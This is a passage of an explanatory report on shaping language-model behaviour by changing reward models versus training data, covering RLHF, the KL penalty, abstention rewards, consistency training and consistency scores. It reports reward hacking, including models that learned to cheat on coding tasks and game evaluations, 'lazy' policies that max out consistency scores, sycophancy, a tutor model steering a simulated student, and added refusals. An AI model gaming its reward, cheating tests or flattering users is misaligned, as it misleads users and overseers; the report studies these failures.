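# Changing reward models rather than training data to shape model behaviour

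## Reward models and how they steer training

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a number. Developers train a language model to produce responses that score higher. They do this during post-training, the second of two stages in building a system such as a chatbot. In the first stage, pretraining, a network learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a very large body of text. The resulting network writes fluently, but when given a question, it may answer or continue with more questions, since both patterns occur in the text it learned from. Post-training makes its behaviour more consistent.

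Reward models came into post-training through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the reward model's score stands in for people's judgement. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied RLHF to a pretrained language model at OpenAI. The company later used RLHF to build InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows instructions, and described the method in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022).

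The language model being trained is called the policy. For any prompt, it assigns each possible response a probability, equal to the product of the probabilities of the response's tokens, each given the ones before it. Supervised fine-tuning trains the policy to imitate examples. Developers collect prompts with example responses, often written by people, and adjust the network's weights to make each token of each example more probable. In reinforcement learning, the policy instead samples its own responses, a reward model or a program scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring responses more probable and low-scoring ones less probable. InstructGPT was trained with supervised fine-tuning first and then reinforcement learning.

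### One training step

Suppose a developer wants a playful tone, and the prompt asks why the sky is blue. The policy samples four responses, known as rollouts, and the reward model scores them 2.1, 1.0, 0.5 and 0.4. The training algorithm subtracts the average, 1.0, from each score, which leaves +1.1, 0, −0.5 and −0.6. It then adjusts the weights slightly, making every token of the first rollout a little more probable in its context and every token of the last two a little less probable. The second rollout has no effect. The algorithm does this for a batch of prompts at once, then samples new rollouts from the updated policy and repeats the process.

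*Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) gives the simplest form of the rule, in which the change in the weights is proportional to (score − baseline) times the gradient of the log-probability of the response. In this example, the baseline is the average of the four scores. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm behind both OpenAI systems, instead uses a learned estimate of the expected score as its baseline, and limits how far a single update can usefully move any token's probability.

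The rule is crude because it uses one score for the whole response. An update reinforces or discourages a good joke in the first line and a dull last line equally, and training can only distinguish them over many rollouts. The score also doesn't show why a response earned it, so if the playful responses happen to be the ones with exclamation marks, the update can't separate playfulness from exclamation marks. The reward model also never scores a behaviour that the policy never samples.

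### Fitting a preference model

For some tasks, a program can compute the score by checking a sum or running code. No such program exists for tone or honesty, so developers can prompt a general language model to score responses against written criteria, or train a preference model on pairs of responses that someone has labelled better and worse.

The labels are comparisons because numerical ratings were inconsistent. An early version of the work by Ziegler and colleagues asked people to rate responses from 1 to 10, but good labellers often used the scale differently, and ratings drifted during training as people adjusted to the policy's changing output. Picking the best of several responses avoided both problems. The scoring network is usually a language model with a small extra layer that converts the network's internal state at the last token of the response into one number, as Lambert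 explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

To get from choices to numbers, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. If r(a) and r(b) are the scores of two responses to the same prompt, then

P(a preferred to b) = sigmoid(r(a) − r(b)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Fitting means choosing the network's weights so that the labellers' actual choices come out as probable as possible. That is the same as minimising the average, over all labelled pairs, of

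loss = −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

Bista sets an exercise in which two responses score 3.0 and 1.2. The difference is 1.8, e^(−1.8) is about 0.165, and 1/1.165 is about 0.86, so the model assigns an 86% probability to a labeller choosing the first response. The loss is −log 0.86, or about 0.15, if the labeller does choose it, and −log 0.14, or about 1.95, if the labeller chooses the other. In the second case, the pressure to change the two scores is six times as strong. Training therefore changes the model little when a label matches a ranking it is already confident in, and much more when the label contradicts that ranking, as a labelling mistake does.

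The formula uses only the difference between two scores. Adding 100 to every score leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged, so a score of 3.0 means little by itself, but a lead of 1 point corresponds to a 73% chance of winning the comparison. OpenAI shifted InstructGPT's reward model so that the human-written demonstrations had an average score of zero, which is harmless. Ziegler and colleagues also rescaled theirs to a variance of 1, which does affect training because it changes the weight of the score relative to the penalty described below.

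The Bradley-Terry model is an approximation. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) notes that it assumes preferences depend only on score differences and are transitive (whoever prefers a to b and b to c will probably prefer a to c), and that both assumptions are violated in practice. A single score per response cannot represent circular preferences or disagreement between people. The InstructGPT labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and a preference model fitted to such labels describes a kind of average labeller, whose preferences may not match any real person's.

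### The penalty for moving away

Developers rarely train a policy on a learned score alone. The standard objective is

expected reward − β × KL(policy, reference model).

The reference model is a frozen copy of the policy from before reinforcement learning. KL divergence measures how far the policy has since moved from it. It is the average of log(policy's probability of y / reference model's probability of y) over responses y sampled from the policy. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Two identical distributions have a divergence of zero, and a response that has become about 2.7 times as probable has a log ratio of one nat. In training, the software runs each sampled response through both networks, subtracts the reference model's log-probability from the policy's, and takes β times the difference off the reward, so a larger β penalizes movement more heavily.

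According to Ziegler and colleagues, the penalty keeps the policy's output varied and within the kinds of text on which the reward model's scores are valid. It was also part of how they defined their style tasks, because labellers judged only whether a continuation was cheerful or vivid, and the researchers relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent.

This objective has an exact solution. For a fixed prompt,

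new probability of y ∝ old probability of y × exp(reward of y / β).

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives the full proof, which takes a few lines. The proof starts with the objective written as a sum over responses and adds a Lagrange multiplier so that the probabilities sum to 1. Setting the derivative with respect to each probability to zero gives log(new) = log(old) + reward/β + a constant, and exponentiating gives the result. It has the same form as the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution in physics, as *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) points out.

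For example, suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and the rarer one scores 1 point higher. At β = 0.5, the rarer response's weight grows by a factor of e², about 7.4, from 0.1 to 0.74. Dividing 0.74 by the new total, 0.9 + 0.74, gives its new probability, 0.45.

| β | Common response | Rarer response | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| before training | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 |
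| 1 | 0.77 | 0.23 | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| 0.1 | 0.0004 | 0.9996 | 2.30 |

At β = 0.5 the policy stops halfway because moving further would add more penalty than reward. If the worse response has a reward of 0 and the better one a reward of 1, moving all the probability to the better response would give a reward of 1 and a penalty of 0.5 × 2.30 = 1.15, for a net of −0.15. The mixture in the table nets 0.25, compared with 0.10 for not moving at all.

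Rewards enter the solution only as reward/β, so doubling every score has the same effect as halving β. Swapping one reward model for another without adjusting β may therefore change the strength of training unintentionally.

The formula also shows how much damage one wrong score can do. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) observes that a language model gives almost every response a nonzero probability, though many are astronomically small. A response that starts out a billion times less likely than another becomes equally likely once its score is higher by 20.7 × β, because the natural logarithm of a billion is about 20.7. At β = 0.1, that is about 2 points. A reward model that overrates one strange kind of text by slightly more than that can, in principle, make it the policy's usual output.

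Real training only approximates the theoretical optimum. The policy has to produce unusual text before training can reinforce it. Ziegler and colleagues tested the approximation on a reward function that they knew exactly. After two million sampled continuations, their policy was still well short of the optimum, though longer training closed most of the gap. Approximation can also make things worse. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that when a network cannot represent the ideal distribution, a small β pushes it towards repeating a few high-scoring outputs, because that is easy to learn. The paper offers this as a qualitative prediction.

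Best-of-n uses the same scores without training anything. It samples n responses and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. In the two-response case, it returns the better response whenever that response appears among the samples, which happens 47% of the time with n = 6 and 99% of the time with n = 44. Best-of-n therefore puts similar pressure on the output to reinforcement learning, and researchers often use it as a stand-in that takes less compute.

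New work such as *Advantage Matching* (2026) still starts from the penalised objective, but some developers now drop the penalty. In *Lecture 10*, Lambert reports that the developers of two large Chinese models, GLM-5 and Kimi K3, did so. A recipe Lambert helped develop for agents that work in a computer terminal also ended at β = 0, because even a small penalty lowered the reward. These recipes rely on rewards that a program can verify, which Lambert considers much less prone to over-optimisation than reward models. They therefore give little reason to drop the penalty when a reward model is estimating qualities such as tone or honesty.

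### Proxy reward and true reward

Training maximises a score called the proxy reward. The designer wants to maximise the true reward, which nobody can compute directly, so experimenters estimate it with correct answers, human judgement or a stronger reward model. According to Goodhart's law, once people optimise a measure, it tends to stop being a good measure of what they cared about. For example, if a call centre pays its staff for short calls, some will hang up on customers with difficult problems. The corresponding stage in training is called over-optimisation, when the proxy reward still rises while the true reward falls.

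A reward model's scores can differ from what the designer wanted because the model predicts the labellers badly, or because the labellers choose something other than what the designer had in mind. The summarisation experiments of Ziegler and colleagues show the second problem, with a policy that learned what the labellers rewarded. Trained with 60,000 human labels, it beat human-written reference summaries in 96% of comparisons on Reddit posts and 84% on news articles, largely by copying. Sentences taken whole from the source made up 71% of its sentences on the Reddit posts and 98% on the news articles. The instructions told labellers to penalise inaccuracy but did not mention copying, and the researchers suspected that some labellers only checked whether a summary matched the source, which is quick. The copying did have a benefit. In a small check of 30 articles from each source, the policy's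 summaries were accurate for 26 Reddit posts and 29 news articles, against 8 and 19 for a model trained on the reference summaries. Whether the copying counts as a failure depends on how much the designer wanted paraphrase, which the score did not measure separately.

### Where a designer can intervene

A designer who dislikes what a model does can change the example responses, the prompts or the score. InstructGPT had a separate dataset for each. Supervised fine-tuning used about 13,000 prompts with demonstrations, and rewriting the demonstrations changes what the policy imitates. Reinforcement learning used about 31,000 prompts without labels, and selecting different prompts changes the situations in which the policy practises. This report is about changing the score, which in InstructGPT came from a reward model that OpenAI fitted to human rankings of responses to 33,000 prompts.

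A preference model has training data too, but adding new comparisons to that data counts as changing the reward model. The policy never imitates the texts in those comparisons and receives only the resulting scores.

An accident at OpenAI showed how strongly reward scores shape a model's behaviour. During the 2019 experiments, a code change reversed the signs of both the reward and the KL penalty, which together kept the text fluent instead of letting it become gibberish. OpenAI had told labellers to give sexually explicit continuations very low ratings, so the policy soon produced nothing else, even from innocent openings. The researchers were asleep and noticed only when the run had finished.

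## When to change the reward and when to change the data

Supervised fine-tuning, unlike reinforcement learning, can make text more probable even if the policy would never have written it. The loss on an example is −log of its probability, so training pushes hardest on text to which the policy assigns the lowest probability. A developer can use this to teach a new output format or an unfamiliar method of proof. But the examples contain no information about the policy's own mistakes. Fine-tuning makes a bad response rarer only by making other responses more probable, since probabilities sum to 1.

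A reward acts only on outputs that the policy samples, but it can directly discourage any of them. If a policy flatters users in a way that nobody thought to write a counterexample for, a reward model that detects flattery will still penalise it.

Rare behaviour is hard to reinforce. If a policy shows a behaviour in 1% of its responses, a group of 16 rollouts has about a 15% chance of containing at least one instance. If the rate is 0.1%, that chance falls to 1.6%. With a pass-or-fail reward, a group without a success provides no learning signal. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common training algorithm, subtracts the group's average score from each rollout's score and divides the difference by the standard deviation, so when every rollout scores 0, every difference is also 0.

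*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) measured the share of mathematics problems that five models of 7 to 8 billion parameters could solve at least once in 256 attempts. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered that share by 0.5 percentage points on average. The researchers then tried three rounds of training, each of which fine-tuned the model on a teacher's worked solutions to 20 problems near the limit of its ability and then applied reinforcement learning. The worked solutions enabled the model to produce some successful responses, which the reward then made more common. This raised the share by 9.8 points over the original models.

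Other work supports this. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) found that the reasoning of models trained on verifiable rewards already occurred in their base models, whereas fine-tuning on a stronger model's output could extend it. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) reached a similar conclusion by studying models' internal activity. It found that reinforcement learning mostly taught models when to use mechanisms they already had. However, *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) points out that the comparison between the two methods is uneven, because a stronger teacher adds knowledge that reinforcement learning never receives. Cai and colleagues also cite work in which longer, carefully controlled reinforcement learning did extend what a model could solve.

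I expect the limit to matter less for a trait such as tone or honesty than for hard mathematics. Most chat models are already playful or candid some of the time, and a graded score usually differs between rollouts even when none is very good.

Preference models also learn from data, so the choice is between data that the policy imitates and data that determines what it is rewarded for. A preference model can learn about rudeness from two rude replies if a label shows which is slightly less rude. But training the policy to imitate the less rude reply would still teach it to be rude.

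### An example in which only the reward changes

Suppose a model is 30% sure of an answer and can either give it or reply "I don't know". If a correct answer scores 1 and everything else scores 0, guessing is worth 0.3 on average and abstaining is worth 0, so training favours guessing. If a wrong answer instead scores −1 and abstaining still scores 0, guessing is worth 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × (−1) = −0.4 on average, so training favours abstaining. Only the reward differs between the two cases; the prompts, the policy and the training algorithm are the same.

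The same thing happens inside a group of rollouts. Suppose ten rollouts contain three correct answers, six wrong ones and one abstention. Under the two-valued reward the average is 0.3, so the abstention and the wrong answers are all 0.3 below it and training discourages them equally. Under the three-valued reward the average is −0.3. The abstention is 0.3 above average, so it becomes more likely, while the wrong answers are 0.7 below.

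In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested this reward with GRPO. Their two-valued version scored everything except a correct answer −1 instead of 0, which makes no difference because GRPO subtracts the average reward and divides by the standard deviation. They compared both rewards with fine-tuning on correct answers and with R-Tuning, which puts abstention into the training data. For R-Tuning, they sampled 256 responses to each training question, relabelled the question "I don't know" if none was correct, and fine-tuned on the result.

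These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B on CRAG, a factual question-answering benchmark, with retrieved web pages to consult:

| Training | Correct (%) | Wrong (%) | Abstained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8 | 43.5 | 7.7 |
| Fine-tuning on correct answers | 50.7 | 49.3 | 0 |
| R-Tuning | 48.4 | 33.1 | 18.5 |
| Two-valued reward | 60.3 | 39.5 | 0.2 |
| Three-valued reward | 56.6 | 19.4 | 24.0 |

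The last two rows show the effect of the reward alone. Scoring abstention separately from error halved the number of wrong answers and lowered accuracy by 3.7 points. The model also mostly abstained when it should have. On a subset of questions that almost no method could answer, the model with the three-valued reward abstained 84.5% of the time, while the one with the two-valued reward answered nearly all of them wrongly.

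Fine-tuning on correct answers did worse than no training in some settings. Without retrieved pages, it raised the same model's average rate of wrong answers across four benchmarks from 53% to 75%. Wei and colleagues suggest that a model trained to imitate answers outside its knowledge learns to produce content outside its knowledge.

R-Tuning is a fairer comparison, and the result is closer. For Qwen 2.5 7B without retrieval, it produced slightly fewer wrong answers on average than the three-valued reward (11.3% against 12.9%), but far fewer correct ones (9.8% against 18.6%). The R-Tuned model abstains too readily. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems unlike the training questions, it abstained 91% of the time, although the untrained model had solved 83% of the problems and the model trained on the three-valued reward solved 85%.

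One reason may be that the "I don't know" labels describe the model as it was before training. Wei and colleagues also tried using the labels in the three-valued reward, giving +1 for abstaining on questions the model had originally failed. This did slightly worse than the simple version. They attributed the difference to the labels going out of date as the model learned.

The reward for abstaining works as a dial. If a correct answer scores 1, a wrong one −1 and an abstention a, guessing pays when the model's chance of being right is above (1 + a)/2. Wei and colleagues tried three settings, and the behaviour moved in the direction that the formula predicts:

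| Reward for abstaining | Guessing pays above | Wrong (%) | Abstained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 26.9 | 15.4 |
| 0 | 50% | 19.4 | 24.0 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 15.8 | 33.7 |

A developer who wants a more cautious model can change one number. With R-Tuning, the equivalent change would mean relabelling the dataset.

The study's main measure, correct answers minus wrong ones, uses the same weights as the reward, which could favour the method trained on that reward. The method still beat R-Tuning when Wei and colleagues changed the measure to add or subtract half a point for each abstention.

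However, a reward is only as good as the program or model that computes it. In one experiment, replacing the language model that checked answers with a simple rule-based checker led the policy to abstain on about 96% of questions and get almost none right. This was likely because the checker rejected correct answers that were worded unexpectedly, so the policy was rarely rewarded for answering.

### A trait pursued through data

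A reward adds little when a developer already has the right response. This can happen with sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user at the expense of accuracy. A model may answer a question correctly when asked plainly, then change its answer when the user suggests a different one. The developer wants the first answer in both cases.

Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, turned this into a fine-tuning method:

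1. Ask the model a question with no misleading cue and save its response, including its step-by-step reasoning.
2. Add a cue to the prompt, such as a user's remark that the answer is probably B. Choose the suggested answer at random, so that the model doesn't simply learn to reject suggestions.
3. Pair the prompt containing the cue with the response to the clean prompt.
4. Fine-tune the model on these pairs, mixed with ordinary instructions and the model's own responses to them.

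Nobody has to label the correct answers. Chua and colleagues used 10,000 such pairs to train GPT-3.5 Turbo and tested it on tasks not in the training data. Before training, a user's suggestion made the model 23 percentage points more likely to choose a particular wrong answer. Training reduced this effect to 3 points. A control model, fine-tuned on its own responses to clean prompts, still showed an effect of 16 points.

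The training partly carried over to eight kinds of bias it had not included. Their average effect fell from 43 points to 27, compared with a fall to 38 for the control. The training barely reduced one of them, the tendency to change a verdict on two responses when their order changes. Chua and colleagues suspect this is because the prompt in that case contains no misleading text for the model to learn to ignore.

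*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to newer models. After training, Gemma 3 27B avoided the user's wrong suggestion 79.5% of the time, up from 67.8%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so 89.2% of the time, up from 86.0%. Accuracy on clean questions changed by about one percentage point for each model.

The main argument for consistency training is that it avoids stale data. A fixed set of example responses goes out of date when the developer changes the rules for good behaviour, and it may also come from a weaker model. Consistency training avoids both problems because the current model generates the examples. It also doesn't require tuning a complex reward function.

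Fine-tuning on old responses from weaker models has had mixed results, and seems to do the most harm when the older model is much weaker. When Irpan and colleagues fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Flash on old responses from GPT-3.5 Turbo, its accuracy on clean questions fell from 90.3% to 66.4%, and it became more sycophantic. In a separate experiment on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals, they used old responses from the previous version of Gemini. These did less damage, and on one test of harmless requests the resulting model was more willing to answer than the one trained on fresh data.

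The method depends on the model already behaving well on the clean prompt, because it reproduces whatever the model does there, including mistakes. For the jailbreak experiment, Irpan and colleagues therefore kept only the harmful requests that the model refused when asked directly.

Training on the policy's own rollouts also reduces sycophancy. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (Han, Fujimoto and colleagues, 2026) lets the policy answer the prompt with the cue, then runs its response through a frozen copy of the model that sees only the clean prompt. Training penalises each token by how much its log-probability under the policy exceeds that under the frozen copy. Across three models, the sycophancy rate fell from 15.4% to 8.1%, compared with 11.2% for the fine-tuning version. Fine-tuning also damaged other abilities in some cases, including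 a 28-point drop on a mathematics benchmark, and the new method largely avoided this.

This method falls between changing the reward and changing the data, since the policy imitates no fixed examples and the developer builds no reward model. The result suggests that some of the benefit people attribute to rewards comes from training on the policy's own responses.

### Preference data with and without a reward model

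Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy directly on preference data. It uses the exact solution of the penalised objective, which links any policy to the reward for which it would be optimal. DPO replaces each score in the Bradley-Terry loss with β × log(policy's probability / reference model's probability), then adjusts the policy's weights to fit the labelled pairs. It takes less compute because it needs no rollouts or separate reward model, but it learns from a fixed set of responses that the policy may no longer give.

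*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) measured how much each part of preference training affected the performance of Tülu 2 13B, an open model, on 11 benchmarks. The choice of preference data mattered most. The model's average score was 56.8 before preference training and between 51.5 and 61.0 after DPO, depending on which of 14 datasets was used. The best dataset had separate ratings for qualities such as helpfulness and truthfulness. The quality of the labels mattered more than the quality of the responses.

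Switching from DPO to PPO with a reward model, on the same data, raised the average score by 0.7 points but lowered truthfulness by 2.5. Moving from a 13-billion to a 70-billion-parameter reward model raised one mathematics score from 53 to 58, but the overall average rose only from 62.2 to 62.8. Better-matched training prompts improved mathematics scores but had little effect on others.

This ranking is a reasonable guide to general chat training in 2024, but I wouldn't rely on it to choose a method for one trait. The benchmarks measured broad ability, and later results for single traits show much larger gaps between methods. Wei and colleagues also used DPO to train abstention, with pairs in which "I don't know" was the preferred answer to questions beyond the model's knowledge. The average score over four benchmarks, counted as correct answers minus wrong ones, was −10.1, compared with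 25.6 for reinforcement learning with the three-valued reward. Collecting new pairs from the updated model raised the score for three rounds, to 12.6, but a fourth round lowered it to −2.0.

In the sycophancy experiments of Irpan and colleagues, DPO was the best method for the smallest model but the worst for Gemini 2.5 Flash, where it reduced resistance to wrong suggestions from 86% to 73%. Success on a smaller model may not carry over to a larger one, so a developer using DPO to shape a trait should test it on the model they plan to use.

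### How well a trained trait lasts

A trait has to persist in new situations and, often, through further training. The best evidence that a trait reward can produce broad changes comes from OpenAI's *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026). The researchers generated conversations that tested fifteen traits, including truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction, in twelve fields such as health and law, and each conversation had criteria for scoring a response. They replaced 5% of a standard reinforcement learning mixture with this material and compared the resulting model with one trained for the same amount on the standard mixture alone.

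The trait-trained model did better on 44 of 53 separate evaluations, and its average gain across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. Improvements were statistically significant on 30 evaluations and declines on 3. When the added conversations covered only health, the model still improved on 17 of 19 evaluations outside health, including one that measures cheating on impossible coding tasks.

The most useful evidence here is a control in which Jagadeesh and colleagues changed only the reward. They trained another model on the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and instruction-following instead of the traits. That model didn't improve significantly on any of ten representative evaluations, while the model rewarded for the traits improved significantly on seven, so exposure to the conversations was not enough. The control doesn't settle whether fine-tuning on good responses to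 those conversations would have worked as well, because both models learned from a reward.

The gain came with more refusals, which rose from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday chat and from 13% to 24% on the alignment evaluations. The extra refusals don't account for the gain, since the trait-trained model was still better on 19 of 20 evaluations in cases where neither model refused.

They then fine-tuned models to give bad medical advice, a kind of training that can make a model behave badly in unrelated areas too. The trait-trained model did learn to give worse medical advice, but the damage spread less:

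| Evaluation | Fall without trait training | Fall with trait training |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| General misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Questions about alignment | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Following OpenAI's behaviour rules | 0.27 | 0.16 |

This evidence is weaker than it looks because the comparison model had not been through reinforcement learning. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that the resistance may therefore come from reinforcement learning in general and not from the trait reward. A better-controlled test used prompts that told the model to act as a bad medical adviser. The average score fell from 0.395 to 0.144 for the model with standard training, and from 0.455 to 0.336 for the trait-trained model.

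A model that resists bad examples may not resist a bad reward. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained an open model, gpt-oss-20b, to follow a written set of rules, including one against gaming evaluations. This training used both data (documents and example answers) and a reward for following the rules. They then trained the model with reinforcement learning on coding tasks where cheating earned a reward.

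After the coding training, the original model's rate of cheating on new coding tasks rose from 3% to 38%, and the models trained on the rules learned to cheat as well. Continuing to reward them for following the rules, in about a quarter of the training material, did not reduce the cheating. The lesson evidently did not transfer from that material, which consisted of single questions and answers, to the long coding sessions where the cheating took place. The earlier training still had some effect on written tasks unlike the coding ones, where these models gamed the stated measure about half as often as the original model did after the same coding training.

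The experiment used one fairly small model, and every coding task could be cheated on, which makes the setup harsher than normal training. Even so, I think that if a later stage of training rewards the opposite of a trait, the developer should fix that reward before adding more examples of good behaviour or a separate reward for it.

### Choosing a route

Many projects need to change both the data and the reward, usually starting with fine-tuning so that the policy produces some outputs worth rewarding. The conditions below can help in deciding which to focus on.

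| Condition | Route to favour | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The policy almost never shows the behaviour | Data first, then reward | There are no good rollouts to reinforce |
| The model already responds well to a cleaner prompt | Data | Its own responses can serve as examples |
| People can recognise the trait more easily than they can write examples of it | Reward | Comparisons or criteria are enough to define the target |
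| The unwanted behaviour takes many forms | Reward | It can penalise forms that no example covers |
| The right response depends on what the policy knows | Reward | Fixed labels go out of date during training |
| The available scorer often rejects good responses | Data, until the scorer improves | The policy will learn the scorer's errors |
| Another stage of training rewards the opposite behaviour | Change that stage's reward | Earlier training may not hold against it |

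## Turning a trait such as consistency into a score

To reward a trait, a developer needs a procedure that turns text into a number, and the trait's name rarely settles which procedure to use. People call a model consistent if it gives the same answer every time, if it answers a reworded question the same way, if it doesn't contradict itself during a conversation, if it stays in character, or if its reasoning leads to the answer it gives. Each of these needs its own score, and a model can do well on one while doing badly on another.

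### Five scores for consistency

Agreement between repeated samples is the easiest to compute. The developer asks the same question many times and counts how often two answers match. If the model gives answer k with probability p_k, then

pairwise agreement = p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + …

As a reward, each rollout can earn the share of the other rollouts that reach the same answer.

For reworded prompts, the condition is what mathematicians call invariance:

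f(g(x)) = f(x)

Here x is the prompt, f(x) is the model's answer, and g is a change to the prompt that should not change the answer. If g adds a user's mistaken opinion, a model whose answer changes is sycophantic. The consistency training in the previous section uses data to teach the model to keep its answer the same in this case.

*Improving Consistency in Retrieval Augmented Systems With Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) uses paraphrases as g, for systems that look up documents before answering. If y₁ to yₙ are the answers to n paraphrases, then

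consistency = average of sim(yᵢ, yⱼ) over all pairs with i ≠ j.

During training, the policy answers each of six paraphrases of a question four times. Each response's reward is its average similarity to the responses to the other paraphrases. Computing this in full would take 480 comparisons per question, so the method compares each response with only three others. It measures similarity with BLEU, which counts shared words and short phrases, because a judge model would take too much compute at this scale.

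A consistency score should compare the meanings of answers, even in multiple-choice tests, because a model that always answers "A" looks perfectly consistent if a program compares only letters. In *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO*, Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026) rewarded models for choosing the same option when its position changed, so they translated each letter back into the option it stood for. They presented each question with its options in five orders and found the option the model chose most often across them. Responses that chose it earned +1 and all others earned −1. In a tie, every response earned −1. Under this rule, a model that always answers "A" averages −0.2.

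For conversations, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, used a judge model. Let J(a, b) be 1 if the judge finds two texts consistent and 0 if it doesn't. For a speaker with persona description P and lines r₁ to r_T,

line-to-line consistency = average over t ≥ 2 of the lowest J(rᵢ, r_t) among all earlier lines rᵢ

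prompt-to-line consistency = average over all t of J(P, r_t).

Line-to-line consistency measures contradiction within the conversation. It takes the lowest value across comparisons with earlier lines, so a conflict with any one of them lowers the score for the whole turn. Prompt-to-line consistency measures fidelity to the persona.

*CORA* (2026) scores whether a model's reasoning matches its final answer by testing for entailment, meaning whether one text implies another. A small trained model estimates whether the reasoning implies the sentence "The final answer is X", where X is the answer given, and training adds the result to the reward.

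Rewarding only correct answers can make a model's reasoning less consistent with its answers. *Answer-Consistent Chain-of-thought Reinforcement Learning For Multi-modal Large Langauge Models* (2025) found that GRPO made models more accurate on questions about images and video, but their reasoning matched their answers less often. A reward that depended on both correctness and consistency fixed this problem. It also raised average accuracy over plain GRPO by 2.2 points on video reasoning and 1.5 points on mathematics.

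### The laziest policy that earns full marks

Before training on a score, a developer can check it on paper by working out which policy would earn full marks with the least ability or effort. If nobody would want that policy, the developer needs a second measure on which it does badly.

Consistency can be scored by how often two samples agree. If a model answers a question correctly with probability 0.6 and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer, two samples are both right with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 and both wrong with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, so they agree with probability 0.52.

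| Policy | Pairwise agreement | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Right with probability 0.6, otherwise one wrong answer | 0.52 | 0.6 |
| Always right | 1 | 1 |
| Always the same wrong answer | 1 | 0 |

Always giving the same wrong answer earns full marks and takes no knowledge at all. Accuracy on questions with known answers exposes it.

Training can move a policy towards either of the two perfect scores, depending on where the policy starts. If p is the chance of a right answer, agreement is p² + (1 − p)², and its slope is 2(2p − 1), which is positive when p is above 0.5 and negative when p is below it. Rewarding agreement therefore pushes a model that is right 60% of the time towards always being right, and one that is right 40% of the time towards always being wrong. Some real training runs have ended at a lazy policy, as a later section describes.

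An average over many questions can hide consistent errors. A model that is always right on 60% of questions and always wrong in the same way on the rest has an agreement score of 1 and an accuracy of 0.6. It helps to report accuracy separately for questions the model mostly got right before training and those it mostly got wrong.

The same check works for the other scores:

| Score | A lazy policy with full marks | A measure that exposes it |
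|---|---|---|
| Same answer to reworded prompts | Reply "It depends on your circumstances" to everything | Accuracy, and similarity between answers to unrelated questions, which should be low |
| Same choice when options move | Always choose the longest option | Share of questions answered correctly in every order |
| No contradiction between turns | Say "Tell me more" every time | Number of specific new facts per turn |
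| Fidelity to a persona | Make polite remarks that would suit anyone | Whether a reader can pick out the persona from several, given only the conversation |
| Reasoning that matches the answer | Pick an answer, then write an argument for it | Accuracy, and whether altering a step of the reasoning changes the answer |

Some researchers measure accuracy alongside consistency. Zheng and colleagues had a model choose the better of two responses, with the responses shown in either order. They reported how often it made the same choice in both orders and how often it was right in both. A model that always prefers the worse response scores 1 on the first measure and 0 on the second.

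As the table suggests, trivial or wrong answers could maximise the paraphrase reward. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval Augmented Systems With Group Similarity Rewards* acknowledges this and recommends adding an accuracy reward wherever correct answers are available. On trivia questions, a 3-billion-parameter model gave exactly the right answer 42.0% of the time before training, 51.5% after training on consistency alone, 54.0% after training on accuracy alone and 60.0% after training on both.

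For long answers with no reference to check against, the method relied on a small KL penalty, and a judge model measured accuracy separately. An 8-billion-parameter model became more consistent on two sets of long-answer questions, while its accuracy rose from 74% to 78% on one and fell from 61% to 59% on the other. According to the paper, a policy may be lazy if its answers share more and more words while a judge finds them less accurate or less alike in content.

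Another option is to change the score so that the lazy policy no longer gets the maximum. *Aligning Thoughts with Answers* (2026) points out that the probability of a model's own answer, given its reasoning, mainly measures whether the two match, so a confident wrong answer would score well. The method instead scores the probability of the correct answer given the reasoning, which gives a low score to a fluent argument for a wrong answer. This requires a known answer for every training question.

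### Simulated people who stay in character

Abdulhai and colleagues wanted to use language models to simulate people, for example to train or test an AI tutor. But these models drift out of character, so one playing a depressed patient may seem cured after a few turns. In earlier work on training a teacher model, the teacher easily persuaded the simulated student to adopt a learning style that was easier to teach, which let the teacher earn reward without teaching better.

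The researchers therefore trained the simulated person and kept the other speaker fixed. The three tasks were open-ended chat between people with written life stories, lessons for students who each had one of 27 learning styles, and therapy sessions for patients who each had one of 100 conditions.

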